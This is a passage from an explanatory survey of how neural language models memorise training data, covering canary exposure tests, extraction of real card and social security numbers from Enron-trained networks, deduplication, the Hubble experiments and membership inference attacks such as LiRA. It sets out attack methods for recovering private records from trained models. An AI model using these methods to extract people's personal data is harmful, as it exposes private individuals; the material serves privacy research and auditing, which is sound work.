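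A sceptic could object that the network was large enough to hold the whole corpus. The researchers stored each weight as a 32-bit number, so the network occupied 2.4 megabytes, while the compressed news text occupied only 1.7. If the objection is right, the experiment would provide no evidence about models that are too small for their data.

Carlini and colleagues answered by restricting every weight to one of 256 values, which needs only 8 bits. This cut the file to 0.6 megabytes, about a third the size of the compressed corpus. The loss rose from 1.18 to 1.19. The canary was still the most probable candidate, and they could still extract it.

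The capacity measurements lead to the same conclusion. At 5 bits per weight, the original network could store about 0.4 megabytes of information, so it was too small for its data even before the rounding.

Overtraining does not explain the result either, because the network memorised the canary while it was still improving on unseen text. A network overtrains when it passes over the same data so often that it starts to fit the details at the expense of new text. The researchers stopped training at the lowest held-out loss to exclude this, and they also tracked exposure during training. With a tenth of the corpus, exposure had reached 3 after one pass and 8 after three. With a twentieth, it peaked at the tenth pass, when the loss on unseen text was lowest, and did not rise further when the network began to overtrain.

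Early stopping looks more effective in recent work on transformers, though not for every kind of detail. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on student essays, job applications and medical cases. Memorisation of personal details kept rising until the models had made about ten times as many passes over the data as they had at the best stopping point, so stopping on time prevented much of it. Stopping helped least with rare, unpredictable details inside otherwise learnable text, because developers choose the stopping point by the average loss, which such details barely affect. The sentence in the Penn Treebank was this kind of detail.

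### Real secrets in the Enron e-mails

A network might treat an artificial canary differently from a real secret. To check, Carlini and colleagues used the e-mails of the energy company Enron, which an American regulator had published after investigating the firm. Some employees had sent each other card numbers and social security numbers. For each employee who had sent at least one such number, the researchers trained a separate network on between 1.7 and 5.6 megabytes of that person's mail, again stopping training at the lowest held-out loss.

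Three of ten secrets were extracted within a few hours: two card numbers, with exposures of 52 and 48, and a social security number, with an exposure of 32. These exposures are close to the amount of information in each number, which is 53 bits for a card number and 30 bits for a social security number.

The other seven were not safe either. One social security number had an exposure of 22, about 8 bits short of the full 30, which places it around 240th in the model's list. A fraudster who could check guesses would need a few hundred attempts instead of hundreds of millions. A card number with an exposure of 36 was around the 150,000th candidate out of ten million billion. The networks had leaked both numbers by the definition used here.

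The Enron test is weaker evidence about size, because it used a much wider network, with two layers of 1,024 units, which works out at more than 12 million weights. At 5 bits each, those weights could hold over 7 megabytes, more than the largest mailbox. The test is good evidence that networks memorise secrets in ordinary correspondence, but the evidence that a network too small for its data does so has to come from the Penn Treebank experiment.

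### One phrase in a billion

The same paper contains the best early evidence on the other side. Smart Compose is the Gmail feature that suggests how to finish a sentence. Its model, an LSTM with millions of weights, learned from the e-mails of millions of users, so a memorised phrase could reach strangers. Carlini and colleagues inserted canaries of five or seven random words, assumed the attacker knew the outer four, and trained the full model on about a billion word sequences.

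A canary that occurred once had negligible exposure. One that occurred 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, which makes it about a thousand times more probable than a random alternative but still far from extractable.

Carlini and colleagues attribute the Smart Compose model's low scores to the quantity of training data. The small network made many passes over the Penn Treebank and so processed its "single" secret many times, whereas the Smart Compose model processed a canary only as often as it occurred among a billion sequences. Lack of capacity cannot explain the low scores, because three words from a vocabulary of 30,000 carry about 45 bits, and even a million weights can store five million bits.

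Another of their experiments fits this explanation. They put one canary into the 100,000 sentence pairs used to train an English–Vietnamese translation model, and it too became about a thousand times more probable than chance. One in 100,000 is the same frequency as 10,000 in a billion. The match is partly luck, because the two models differed in design and number of passes, but frequency clearly explains more than capacity does.

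A large corpus gives a secret some protection by making it a smaller part of training, not by filling up the model and pushing the secret out, as the argument from size supposes. That protection weakens whenever the secret occurs more often or a developer fine-tunes the model on a small collection.

### Canaries in modern language models

The basic finding also holds for transformers. Morris and colleagues trained one with 20 million parameters on more English text than it could store. The training set happened to include a sequence of Japanese words, and the full model could reproduce the whole sequence from a single token.

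In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of corpus size at a far larger scale. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text, and inserted the same biographies, book passages and test questions up to 256 times each. With the number of copies held fixed, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised nearly every type of text less well when trained on the larger corpus. When the researchers inserted the texts only during the first quarter of training, a 1-billion-parameter model no longer showed any memorisation of them at the end.

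By the previous section's estimates, even the smaller corpus held about ten times as much information as the 8-billion-parameter model could store. Yet when a made-up biography appeared 16 times in that corpus, an attacker who already had most of it could infer the missing details with nearly 100% accuracy. An attacker who had only the person's name did much worse.

Even a secret that occurs just once can leave a measurable trace. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens (140 per parameter) that included several kinds of canary. Membership inference did better than chance on canaries that appeared once, but a standard test detected no trace of ordinary text that appeared once. Detecting a canary's trace falls far short of extracting the canary, but the signal is stronger than the negligible one from Smart Compose.

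*On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) reports a modern version of the Enron test that uses real secrets. The Enron e-mails are part of the Pile, a large public collection of training text. The researchers prompted seven models trained on the Pile, with between 70 million and 6 billion parameters, and checked every e-mail address and phone number in 315,000 responses against the data. Of the values that occurred once in the data, they recovered 3 of 1,806 addresses and 8 of 564 phone numbers. The models leaked a far larger share of the values that occurred dozens of times, as the next section discusses.

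Most of what looks like leaked personal data is invented. One of the seven, GPT-Neo-1.3B, produced an average of 1,632 different e-mail addresses per run, and only 27 of them were in the Enron data. Even a correct address may not have been memorised. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) reports 276 correct hits from a 1.3-billion-parameter model, of which 253 were Gmail addresses that overlapped heavily with cues in the prompt. Anyone who knows a person's name can often guess such an address. This is a good reason to discount some reports of leakage, but not the canary results, because the words "The random number is" don't help anyone guess 281265017.

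Real training data also contains strings as random as any canary. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) found thousands of them in public training collections, mostly the long codes that software computes to identify files. An auditor can generate new codes of the same type and see how the model ranks the real one among them. This test works on a model that has already been trained, whereas the original method requires adding canaries before training.

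*Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) showed that a canary's score also depends heavily on how the tester sets up the experiment. The team fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model with about 20 billion parameters, on about 10,000 questions from bank customers. Sixty-four of the customers were canaries, and the model was trained to include each one's four-digit reference code in its reply. With 10,000 possible codes, exposure can't exceed 13.29.

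The median canary reached that ceiling by 16 appearances when the customer's message did not contain the code. When the message contained it, median exposure was still below 1.2 after 64 appearances, because the model had learned to copy the code from the message instead of memorising it. An audit that used only codes included in the message would have found almost no memorisation, even though the model readily memorises codes that are not included.

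Other choices changed the score almost as much. With hidden codes and eight appearances each, canaries placed early in training had a median exposure of 3.68, compared with 13.29 for those placed late, when the learning rate (how strongly each training step adjusts the weights) stayed constant. When the learning rate shrank during training, as it often does in practice, the order reversed, with 8.76 for early canaries and 1.32 for late ones. Canaries that appeared four times scored 3.36 on their own, but reached the maximum score when the training data also included others that appeared more often.

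A low exposure score therefore indicates low risk only for records that resemble the canary and reach the model in the same way, so the Smart Compose result may not apply to every rare phrase in every large corpus. Model size does not explain these differences. Exposure ranged from about 1 to the maximum at a fixed size of 20 billion parameters, which is enough to store a 13-bit code billions of times over.

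## Which training records get memorised

In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026), memorisation scores for training sequences cluster at the two ends of the scale in every model tested. This is evidence against the average version of the argument from size, which assumes that training divides a model's capacity roughly evenly among the records. Whether a record scores high or low depends largely on how unpredictable it is and how often it appears.

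### How a record gets into the weights

A language model's last layer gives every possible next token a score and turns the scores into probabilities. If the correct token had probability *p*, then training pushes its score *s* upwards with a strength of

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial s}=1-p$$

where *L* is the loss, here in natural-log units. A token that the model already expected with probability 0.98 gives a push of 0.02. A random digit, which the model can only guess, has a probability of 0.1 and gives a push of 0.9, which is 45 times stronger.

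The model soon learns to predict the ordinary words in the line about the key safe at 14 Alder Row, because they also appear in thousands of other sentences, and those words then stop contributing to the weight updates. The six digits appear only in this line, so each time the model trains on it, the weights shift strongly towards predicting them.

But the model uses the same weights for all the other records. It may train on billions of tokens of other text before the line appears again, and each batch adjusts the weights to fit that text. Most of these updates have nothing to do with Alder Row, but together they gradually erase what the model learned from the line. The model retains the code if the code appears often enough to be relearned faster than the rest of training erases it.

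*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Hedderich, 2026) traced both forces in the Pythia models, an open family often used for such research. In memorised sequences, whether duplicated or rare, the influences within a sequence tended to reinforce one another. For the duplicated sequences, other training influences pulled the model in different directions and caused forgetting, which explains why these sequences needed so many copies. Some rare sequences stay memorised after few appearances because the rest of training happens not to work against them.

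*Memory Dial* (2026) describes a training method with an adjustable pressure to memorise. Raising the pressure from 0 to 0.8 cut the loss on the endings of rare sequences from 36.8 to 29.7, the largest fall in any frequency group. Common sequences started at 32.4 and had a lower loss than rare ones at every setting, so less pressure is needed to memorise them.

In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues trained models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters and measured how often each model's top guess for the next token of its training text was right. Larger models generally reached a given score after fewer passes over the data. They also forgot less, with their scores levelling off at a higher floor. Accuracy rose faster on nouns and numbers than on verbs and adjectives, which matters for privacy because private records consist mostly of names and numbers.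 The measure also counts correct guesses that a model could have made from general patterns, so it overstates memorisation in the sense used here.

### Why an accurate learner may have to memorise

Memorisation might be a fault of present training methods that better ones would avoid. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that for many kinds of data it is not. The argument concerns classifiers, and it counts a label as memorised when the model gets it right only because that example was in the training set:

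$$\text{mem}(i)=\Pr[\text{correct on }x_i\mid\text{trained with }x_i]-\Pr[\text{correct on }x_i\mid\text{trained without }x_i]$$

Real data has a long tail. Photographs of birds, for example, fall into a few common kinds and a great many rare ones, such as an unusual species in an unusual pose. Suppose a training set has 10,000 bird photographs, and 1,000 rare kinds each make up one in 10,000 of all bird photographs. About 368 of these kinds will appear in the training set exactly once. If there are also ten million freak kinds, each making up one in 100 million of all bird photographs, about 1,000 of those will appear exactly once as well.

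The learner now has nearly 1,370 one-off pictures and can't tell which 368 are useful. Memorising the labels of those 368 would let it recognise kinds that make up 3.7% of all future photographs, while memorising the other 1,000 would add about 0.001%. It therefore has to memorise all the labels or give up most of the 3.7%.

Feldman's theorem makes this general. A learner's expected error is at least the best achievable error plus τ₁ for every one-off example that it gets wrong, where

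$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbb E[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb E[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

Here *n* is the number of training examples and α is the frequency of a kind, so τ₁ is the expected frequency of a kind that has appeared exactly once. In the bird example it is 0.27/*n*. Feldman also analysed a case with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, in which the *i*-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. About 17% of the examples are one-offs, and τ₁ is at least 0.47/*n*. With ten equally common classes, a learner that doesn't fit the one-offs has an error about 7 percentage points above the best achievable error of 15%.

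The theorem requires a learner to memorise only labels, and a label chosen from ten classes carries just 3.3 bits. It also assumes that the learner cannot work out the label of a rare kind of example from the other examples. If general patterns predict the label, the learner does not need to memorise it.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real images. They trained thousands of classifiers, each on a random 70% of the data, so that every image was present for some and absent for others. This avoided the millions of runs needed to retrain a classifier without each image in turn. In ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. Removing these images from the training data lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random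 lowered it by 2.6.

That gap is modest, but there is stronger evidence for the theory's more specific prediction that, if one-off examples matter, some test images should depend on a single memorised training image. Feldman and Zhang found 1,462 ImageNet test images, 2.9% of the test set, on which a memorised training image raised the chance of a correct answer by at least 15 percentage points. For 1,298 of them, only one training image had an effect that large. In CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures, removing the influential training images cut accuracy on the affected test images from 72% to 45%, which accounted for nearly all of the overall loss in accuracy.

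Part of the effect comes from how people assembled the collections, because the most influential training images were almost always near-duplicates of the test image or came from the same series of photographs. But more than 80% of the pairs had a weaker influence, and most of those showed similar but separate scenes. A more serious limitation is that image classifiers like these usually have more weights than training examples, so they can memorise every label. The experiment shows that memorised labels are useful, but not what a model does when it can't memorise them all.

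### When the irrelevant details have to stay

A model that leaks a whole record reveals much more than one that leaks a few bits of a label. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) proved in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* that for some tasks an accurate model must retain much of the content of its training records, including details irrelevant to the task.

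In one of these tasks, every record is a list of yes-or-no features and belongs to one of many clusters. Each cluster has fixed values for a few features, and the rest are set by coin toss. The learner must identify a new record's cluster. If it has seen only one example from a cluster, it cannot tell which features are fixed.

Suppose there are 1,000 clusters with one example each, and each cluster fixes about 400 of 10,000 features. A new record agrees with the example from its own cluster on about 5,200 features, because they share the 400 fixed ones and half of the others. It agrees with an unrelated example on about 5,000, but the closest of the 999 unrelated examples typically reaches about 5,160. The learner can therefore usually pick the right cluster, by a narrow margin. If it keeps only half of the features to save space, the right example agrees on about 2,600 of them and the closest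 wrong one on about 2,615, so the learner is usually wrong. It therefore needs most of the 10,000 features to find the cluster, even though about 9,600 of them are noise.

For a dataset *X* of *n* records with *d* features each, a model *M* and the true process *P* behind the data, the theorem states

$$I(X;M\mid P)=\Omega(nd)$$

The left side is the same kind of quantity as the unintended memorisation that Morris and colleagues measured with random strings. The right side means at least a fixed fraction of the *nd* bits in the dataset, however large *n* and *d* become. The result holds for any learner whose accuracy is close to the best achievable. Brown and colleagues proved a stronger result for a second task, predicting the next symbol of a noisy sequence, where a near-optimal model must contain almost all the information in a large subset of its training examples.

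On such tasks the argument from size is correct, because a model much smaller than its data cannot hold a fixed fraction of it. For the same reason, the model cannot be near-optimal. With plentiful data this trade-off between size and performance disappears, and for some of the tasks an exponentially smaller model would then do as well.

The theorem assumes that a good share of the records are each the only example of their cluster. If the dataset grows well beyond the number of clusters, no such records remain and memorisation is no longer required. The proof also assumes that the clusters are independent, so that learning about one doesn't help with another. Brown and colleagues call this a significant simplification for language or images. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far such results apply to typical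 datasets.

Large language models give another reason for doubt. By the earlier estimate, a model with 8 billion parameters can store only about 1/1,500 of the specific information in 15 trillion tokens, yet such models predict text well. Either web text has far more shared structure than these artificial tasks, or the models are well short of the best achievable accuracy, and probably both are true.

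The theorem also concerns the information in the model, which an outsider may be unable to extract. However, when Brown and colleagues trained simple classifiers on synthetic data from the cluster task, an attacker who could only query the classifiers recovered on average over 97% of the bits of the one-off records.

*Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) extended the result to clusters with several examples. For clusters shaped like a bell curve in *d* dimensions, a learner with *n* examples of a cluster must memorise on the order of *d*/*n* bits about them. For the clusters with fixed features, the number of bits it must memorise falls by a factor of four with each further example. Different examples of a cluster share only what is relevant, so the learner needs only a few to separate the pattern from the noise.

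Exact copies of a record have the opposite effect. They repeat its noise as consistently as its pattern, so training reinforces both.

### Copies in the training data

Web-scale training sets contain many copies of the same text. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found one 61-word sentence of wedding advice 61,036 times in C4, a 350-gigabyte collection of web pages whose makers had already removed many duplicates. Exact copies of passages at least 50 tokens long made up 7% of the tokens in C4 and 19% in RealNews, a collection of news articles.

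Lee and colleagues found exact copies by sorting every position in the corpus by the text that follows it, which puts repeated passages next to each other. To find pages that differ in a few words, they compared the sets of five-token phrases in whole documents. Many of these pages were machine-made, such as flight advertisements in which only the cities and dates change.

They then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on C4, with and without the duplicates, and generated 100,000 samples from each model without a prompt. After one pass over the original data, 1.9% of the generated tokens belonged to passages of 50 or more tokens copied from the training set. Removing exact copies reduced this to 0.14%, and removing near-duplicate documents reduced it to 0.19%. The models trained on deduplicated data predicted new text about as well as the model trained on the original data, and sometimes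 better. A second pass over the deduplicated data raised the two figures to 0.17% and 0.26%, as expected if a repeated pass acts much like a second copy.

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, measured how often models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters reproduced sequences from their training data. A sequence that occurred ten times in the training data appeared in the output about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once, so over that range output grew roughly with the cube of the number of copies. The curve was nearly the same at every sequence length they tried, which suggests that the steep rise is not explained by token probabilities multiplying along a passage. Raising the probability of each token by a third would make a passage of 100 characters, or about 25 tokens, over a thousand times more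 likely, but the increase would be larger for longer passages.

They also tested two of Lee and colleagues' models in more depth. In a million samples, the model trained on the original C4 produced 1,427,212 different 400-character passages from its training data. The model trained without exact copies produced 68,090, a twentyfold reduction but still a lot of copied text. The modern Enron test described earlier fits the same pattern.

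Recent models still copy from their training data, and not only the repeated parts. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) counts how often copied passages occur in the training data of Comma, a language model trained on the public Common Pile collection. Of 1,767 passages the model produced without a prompt, 40% began with 50 tokens that occur at least 100 times in the data, but 18% began with 50 tokens that occur only once. These counts miss near-copies, which may exist for some of the 18%. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* concludes that the total number of memorised sequences has grown because changes in model design and training have outweighed the benefit of deduplication.

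### Hubble: setting the number of copies at random

Text that is often repeated on the web differs from other text in more than its number of copies. Much of it is boilerplate, which is easy to predict anyway, so counting copies in existing training data cannot show that repetition caused the memorisation. Wei and colleagues designed the Hubble models to separate the effect of repetition from these other differences. They randomly assigned each biography, book passage or test question to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in the training data, and removed 7,540 existing documents that overlapped with these texts. The texts with no copies serve as the comparison. For each combination of model size and corpus size, the team also trained a matching model without any insertions.

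Including repeated copies, the inserted texts totalled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the 100-billion-token corpus and 0.016% of the 500-billion-token corpus.

The table gives results for the larger corpus. Each figure is the probability that a randomly chosen inserted text has a lower loss under the model than a randomly chosen text that was left out, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

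| Copies in 500 billion tokens | Book passages, 1B model | Book passages, 8B model | Biographies, 1B model | Biographies, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The corresponding figures for the 8-billion-parameter twin that was not trained on the texts stay between 0.49 and 0.55, so the rise in the table comes from training on the texts.

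The larger model memorises records from fewer copies, as the argument from size would predict. It scores 0.73 with 16 copies of a book passage, while the smaller model needs 64 copies to reach that score. The biographies show a similar gap. In this range, making the model eight times larger has about the same effect as making four times as many copies. But the effect of size is small compared with that of repetition, since in both models a single copy is barely detectable and 256 copies are unmistakable.

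Since the larger corpus weakened memorisation, Wei and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on how frequent a text is relative to the size of the corpus. If relative frequency were all that mattered, 16 copies in 100 billion tokens would carry the same risk as 80 in 500 billion, but two corpus sizes are too few to test such an exact rule. Forgetting may also contribute, because a text with 16 copies comes up about once every 3,000 training steps with the smaller corpus and about once every 15,000 with the larger, which gives the model more time to forget it between copies. For someone deciding what to train on, it makes little difference whether the lower relative frequency or the extra forgetting reduces memorisation.

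Models trained on the smaller corpus, of 100 billion tokens, answered more questions correctly on three of the inserted tests even when the training data contained each question and answer just once. Word-for-word recall took more repetition. Inserted Wikipedia passages could be identified from the 8-billion-parameter model's loss at 4 copies, but word-for-word recall of them began to rise only at 16.

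Memorisation also varied within a single record. The models reproduced e-mail addresses from the biographies much more readily than the surrounding details, and had trouble reproducing occupations.

### Forgetting, and what late data does

To study timing, Wei and colleagues trained six more 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, inserting the texts during only one half or one quarter of training. They checked memorisation every 2,000 steps. Memorisation of texts with 256 copies rose while the copies were being inserted, peaked after the last one, and then declined. This is why texts inserted only in the first quarter left no measurable trace by the end of training. The final model memorised more when the copies came in the last quarter than when they were spread over the whole of training.

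Wei and colleagues therefore advise developers to put sensitive data early in training, which is sensible but may not work in every case. Tirumala and colleagues' results suggest that larger models would forget less than the Hubble models did. In OpenAI's fine-tuning experiment, described in the previous section, early canaries scored higher than late ones when the learning rate shrank during training. Hubble's learning rate also shrank, to a tenth of its peak, but the late texts were still memorised more, so the best place for sensitive data evidently depends on the training schedule. The Hubble tests also give only a lower limit on what a model has memorised, because a better attack might find traces that they missed.

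Deduplication software that removes only identical passages would leave paraphrases in place, and models can still leak personal details from those. The researchers trained another set of Hubble models on biographies that were paraphrased differently each time instead of repeated word for word. An attacker who knew everything about a person except one detail could pick that detail from a list of candidates in up to 89% of cases, compared with 100% for exact copies. An attacker who had only the person's name did better against the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases than against the one trained on exact copies, at least for the most repeated biographies.

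### Which records a larger corpus protects

A larger corpus protects some records. If a letter still appears on only one web page when the corpus grows from 100 billion tokens to 500 billion, its share of the training data falls to a fifth. The social security number in the Penn Treebank lacked this protection because that dataset is small.

Text that people keep copying is different, because the number of copies grows with the corpus. The 61-word wedding sentence occurred 61,036 times in C4's training set and 61 times in its much smaller validation set, which is about 0.02% of the documents in each. A sample of the same web ten times larger would contain about ten times as many copies, so the sentence's share of the training data would stay the same. The same applies to software licences, agency news stories, leaked files that people repost, and popular books, some of which models have memorised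 whole. The number of tokens per parameter doesn't measure how exposed such texts are, because it counts repeated copies the same way as new text.

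## Telling whether a record was in the training data

Membership inference is the least demanding attack on a model, because the attacker already has the record and only wants to know whether it was in the training data. The attack is older than language models, and its earliest well-known form targeted a table of averages rather than a model.

### Tracing one person from a table of averages

In 2008 Nils Homer and colleagues showed that the published averages of a genetic study can reveal whether a particular person took part. Such studies used to publish how common each of many thousands of genetic variants was among their patients, which seemed harmless because every figure was an average over the whole group. After the paper appeared, the US National Institutes of Health removed such tables from its open websites.

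A simplified version shows why the attack works. Suppose a study has *n* people and records *d* yes-or-no features for each, written as +1 and −1. In the population at large, the features are independent and each is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The study publishes only the average x̄ⱼ of each feature. To test someone with features *y*ⱼ, the attacker computes

$$S=\sum_{j=1}^{d} y_j\,\bar x_j$$

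A term is positive when the person and the published average deviate from the population average in the same direction. For an outsider, such agreements are a matter of luck, so *S* scatters around zero with a standard deviation of √(*d*/*n*). A member's own feature is part of each average and adds 1/*n* to each term, so a member's score centres on *d*/*n* instead. The gap between members and outsiders, measured in standard deviations, is

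$$\frac{d/n}{\sqrt{d/n}}=\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

With 1,000 people and 10,000 features, the gap between members and outsiders is about 3.2 standard deviations. One person's effect on any single average is about a thirtieth of that average's random scatter, but 10,000 such effects add up. If the attacker sets the threshold so that 1% of outsiders pass it, about 80% of members will pass.

The table contains 10,000 numbers and the data 10 million, so the release has a thousand times fewer numbers. In bits it is only about a hundred times smaller, because an average takes about ten bits to write down and a yes-or-no feature takes one. If the study published only the sign of each average, the release would be a thousand times smaller in bits as well. The gap would then shrink to 2.5 standard deviations, and the attacker would still identify 58% of members at the same rate of false alarms.

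The attack's success depends on *d*/*n*, the number of published figures per person, rather than on the ratio of release to data, which is 1/*n* however many features the study publishes. With 100 features instead of 10,000, the table is still a thousand times smaller than the data, but the gap is only 0.3 standard deviations and the attack is nearly useless.

Real genomes make the attack harder, because neighbouring variants tend to occur together and so carry less information than the same number of independent features. But Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proved in 2015 that a similar attack works even when the published averages are considerably distorted, and that the attacker can use data from one other person in the population instead of detailed population statistics.

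### How much protection follows from size

A model's weights are not a table of averages, but a similar calculation limits what anyone can infer from them. Let β be the detection rate, meaning the share of members that an attack correctly flags, and α the false-positive rate, the share of non-members that it flags by mistake. For independent records, the limit on total memorisation implies that

$$\beta\log_2\frac{\beta}{\alpha}+(1-\beta)\log_2\frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha}\;\le\;\frac{C}{N}$$

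where *C* is the model's capacity, *N* is the number of training records, and both rates are averages over all records. The left side is the information about membership that the attack would have to get from the model. Catching half of all members at a false-positive rate of 1% takes only 2.3 bits per record, far less than the 20 bits of a six-digit code.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, the earlier model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens has an average capacity of an eighth of a bit for each 64-token passage, so no attack can identify more than about 7% of training passages at a false-positive rate of 1%. For a 1,000-token document, the average capacity is nearly 2 bits and the limit rises to about 44%. These limits apply to the average over all records, and real attacks on large models stay well below them.

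### From a low loss to a likelihood ratio

The simplest attack on a language model computes the model's loss on the record and classifies the record as training data if the loss is below some threshold. Training lowers the loss on the records it uses, so they should have a lower loss on average than other records. But loss also depends on how difficult the text is. Easy text that wasn't in the training data can have a lower loss than difficult text that was, so the threshold sorts records mostly by difficulty.

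A better attack asks whether the loss is low *for that record*, which requires other models for comparison. LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack, is among the strongest of this kind. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, describe how it works. The attacker trains many reference models on random halves of a pool of text, so that each record is in the training data of about half of them. For a record *x*, this gives one set of losses from models that trained on it and another from models that did not. The attacker fits a probability curve to each set and compares how well the two curves explain the loss ℓ of the model under attack:

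$$\Lambda(x)=\frac{p_{\text{in}}(\ell)}{p_{\text{out}}(\ell)}$$

Suppose a record has an average loss of 2.90 under the reference models that trained on it and 3.00 under the others, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both cases. If the losses are normally distributed, a loss of 2.88 under the model under attack is about 16 times as likely if that model trained on the record as if it did not. An attacker could not infer this from the 2.88 alone, without the reference losses.

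Researchers usually summarise an attack by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, with 0.5 for chance, as in the Hubble table. But an AUC near 0.5 can conceal a serious risk to some members. If an attack identifies 1% of members with certainty and only guesses about the rest, its AUC is 0.505, yet in a training set of a million patients it exposes 10,000 of them. The detection rate at a very low false-positive rate shows this risk more clearly. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack catches 1.1% of members, eleven times what guessing would.

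### A scaling law for the average record

Morris and colleagues used the simple loss threshold to work out how membership inference depends on the size of the model and of its training data. They trained many models on deduplicated web text, cut into 64-token passages, and fitted a curve to the attack's success. In terms of *t*, the number of tokens per parameter, the curve is roughly

$$\text{score}\approx\frac12\left(1+\frac{1.34}{1+e^{\,0.52\,t-1.13}}\right)$$

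The score is F1, which combines the share of members caught with the share of accusations that are correct, and 0.5 is chance. (The 2025 preprint prints the law with capacity divided by data size. Taken literally, that would send the score towards 1 as the data grow without limit. The dataset sizes that the preprint itself predicts fit only if the ratio is the other way up, as it is here.)

They then tested the law on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using amounts of data for which the law predicted a high, a medium and a low score.

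| Tokens per parameter | Predicted score | Observed score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 3.2 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 7 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The formula fits well, especially at the two ends of the range. At 20 tokens per parameter, it gives 0.5001. Large language models now train on hundreds or thousands of tokens per parameter, so the formula predicts that the attack would do no better than random guessing on them.

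This is the best quantitative support for the argument from size, but it covers a particular case. The score is an average over ordinary passages, and deduplication had removed the records that models memorise most readily. The attack also does not adjust for how difficult the text is, so its failure might mean that the model holds no trace of the record, or just that loss alone is a poor way to find one.

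### Stronger attacks on pretrained models

To find out which, Hayes and colleagues ran LiRA at a scale that earlier researchers had thought would take too much compute. They trained more than 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters each, on up to about 50 million documents from C4. In their main test, they trained each model for one pass over its data, at 20 tokens per parameter.

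| Parameters | AUC of LiRA |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.678 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

All of these are above chance at a ratio where the scaling law predicts nothing to detect, so the loss threshold fails partly because it is a weak attack. But none reaches 0.7, even with 128 reference models per attack. Using more would hardly have helped, since doubling the number from 256 to 512 improved the AUC by only 0.2%.

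When Hayes and colleagues trained models on 20 tokens per parameter, training records were not consistently easier or harder to detect in larger models. Detection rose steadily with model size when they instead trained every model on the same 8.3 million documents. A developer who adds parameters without adding data should therefore expect more leakage of this kind, which agrees with the scaling law.

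Repeating the training data also made its records easier to identify. With the same amount of training, the AUC for a 44-million-parameter model was 0.620 after one pass over the full training set and 0.744 after two passes over half of it. For the 140-million-parameter model, the AUC rose from 0.573 to 0.797 with ten passes.

Shrinking the training set did not always increase leakage. For the 140-million-parameter model, AUC peaked at 0.753 with about a million documents, or roughly 3 tokens per parameter, and was below 0.7 for both very small and very large training sets. The scaling law would predict nearly perfect detection for the smallest set. But one pass over 50,000 documents is probably too little training for a model to memorise much of any of them, even if it has the capacity.

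An AUC of 0.75 is also weaker evidence about an individual record than it seems. Hayes and colleagues trained a model with 302 million parameters 127 times on the same half a million documents, changing only the random seed that sets their order. The AUC barely changed between runs. Yet at a false-positive rate of 2%, the attack's decisions on 18% of members were statistically indistinguishable from coin tosses, with about half the runs giving each answer. An attacker sees only one of those runs, so a correct identification may depend as much on the order of the documents as on any lasting property of the record. Forgetting may partly explain this, since documents from late in training were easier to detect.

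### One document in a released model

Reference models with a billion parameters are still small, and 20 tokens per parameter is low by current standards. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful test on a model trained with a full modern recipe. The model is OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI with about a billion parameters. It was pretrained on 4 trillion tokens, then trained on 50 billion tokens in a final stage called mid-training. The institute has published the data and their exact order.

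The researchers repeated the mid-training stage with some of the original text replaced. They assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, matched for source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one from each pair to insert. They used the institute's own run, which had the same data in every other position, as the reference, which is a closer comparison than any real attacker would have.

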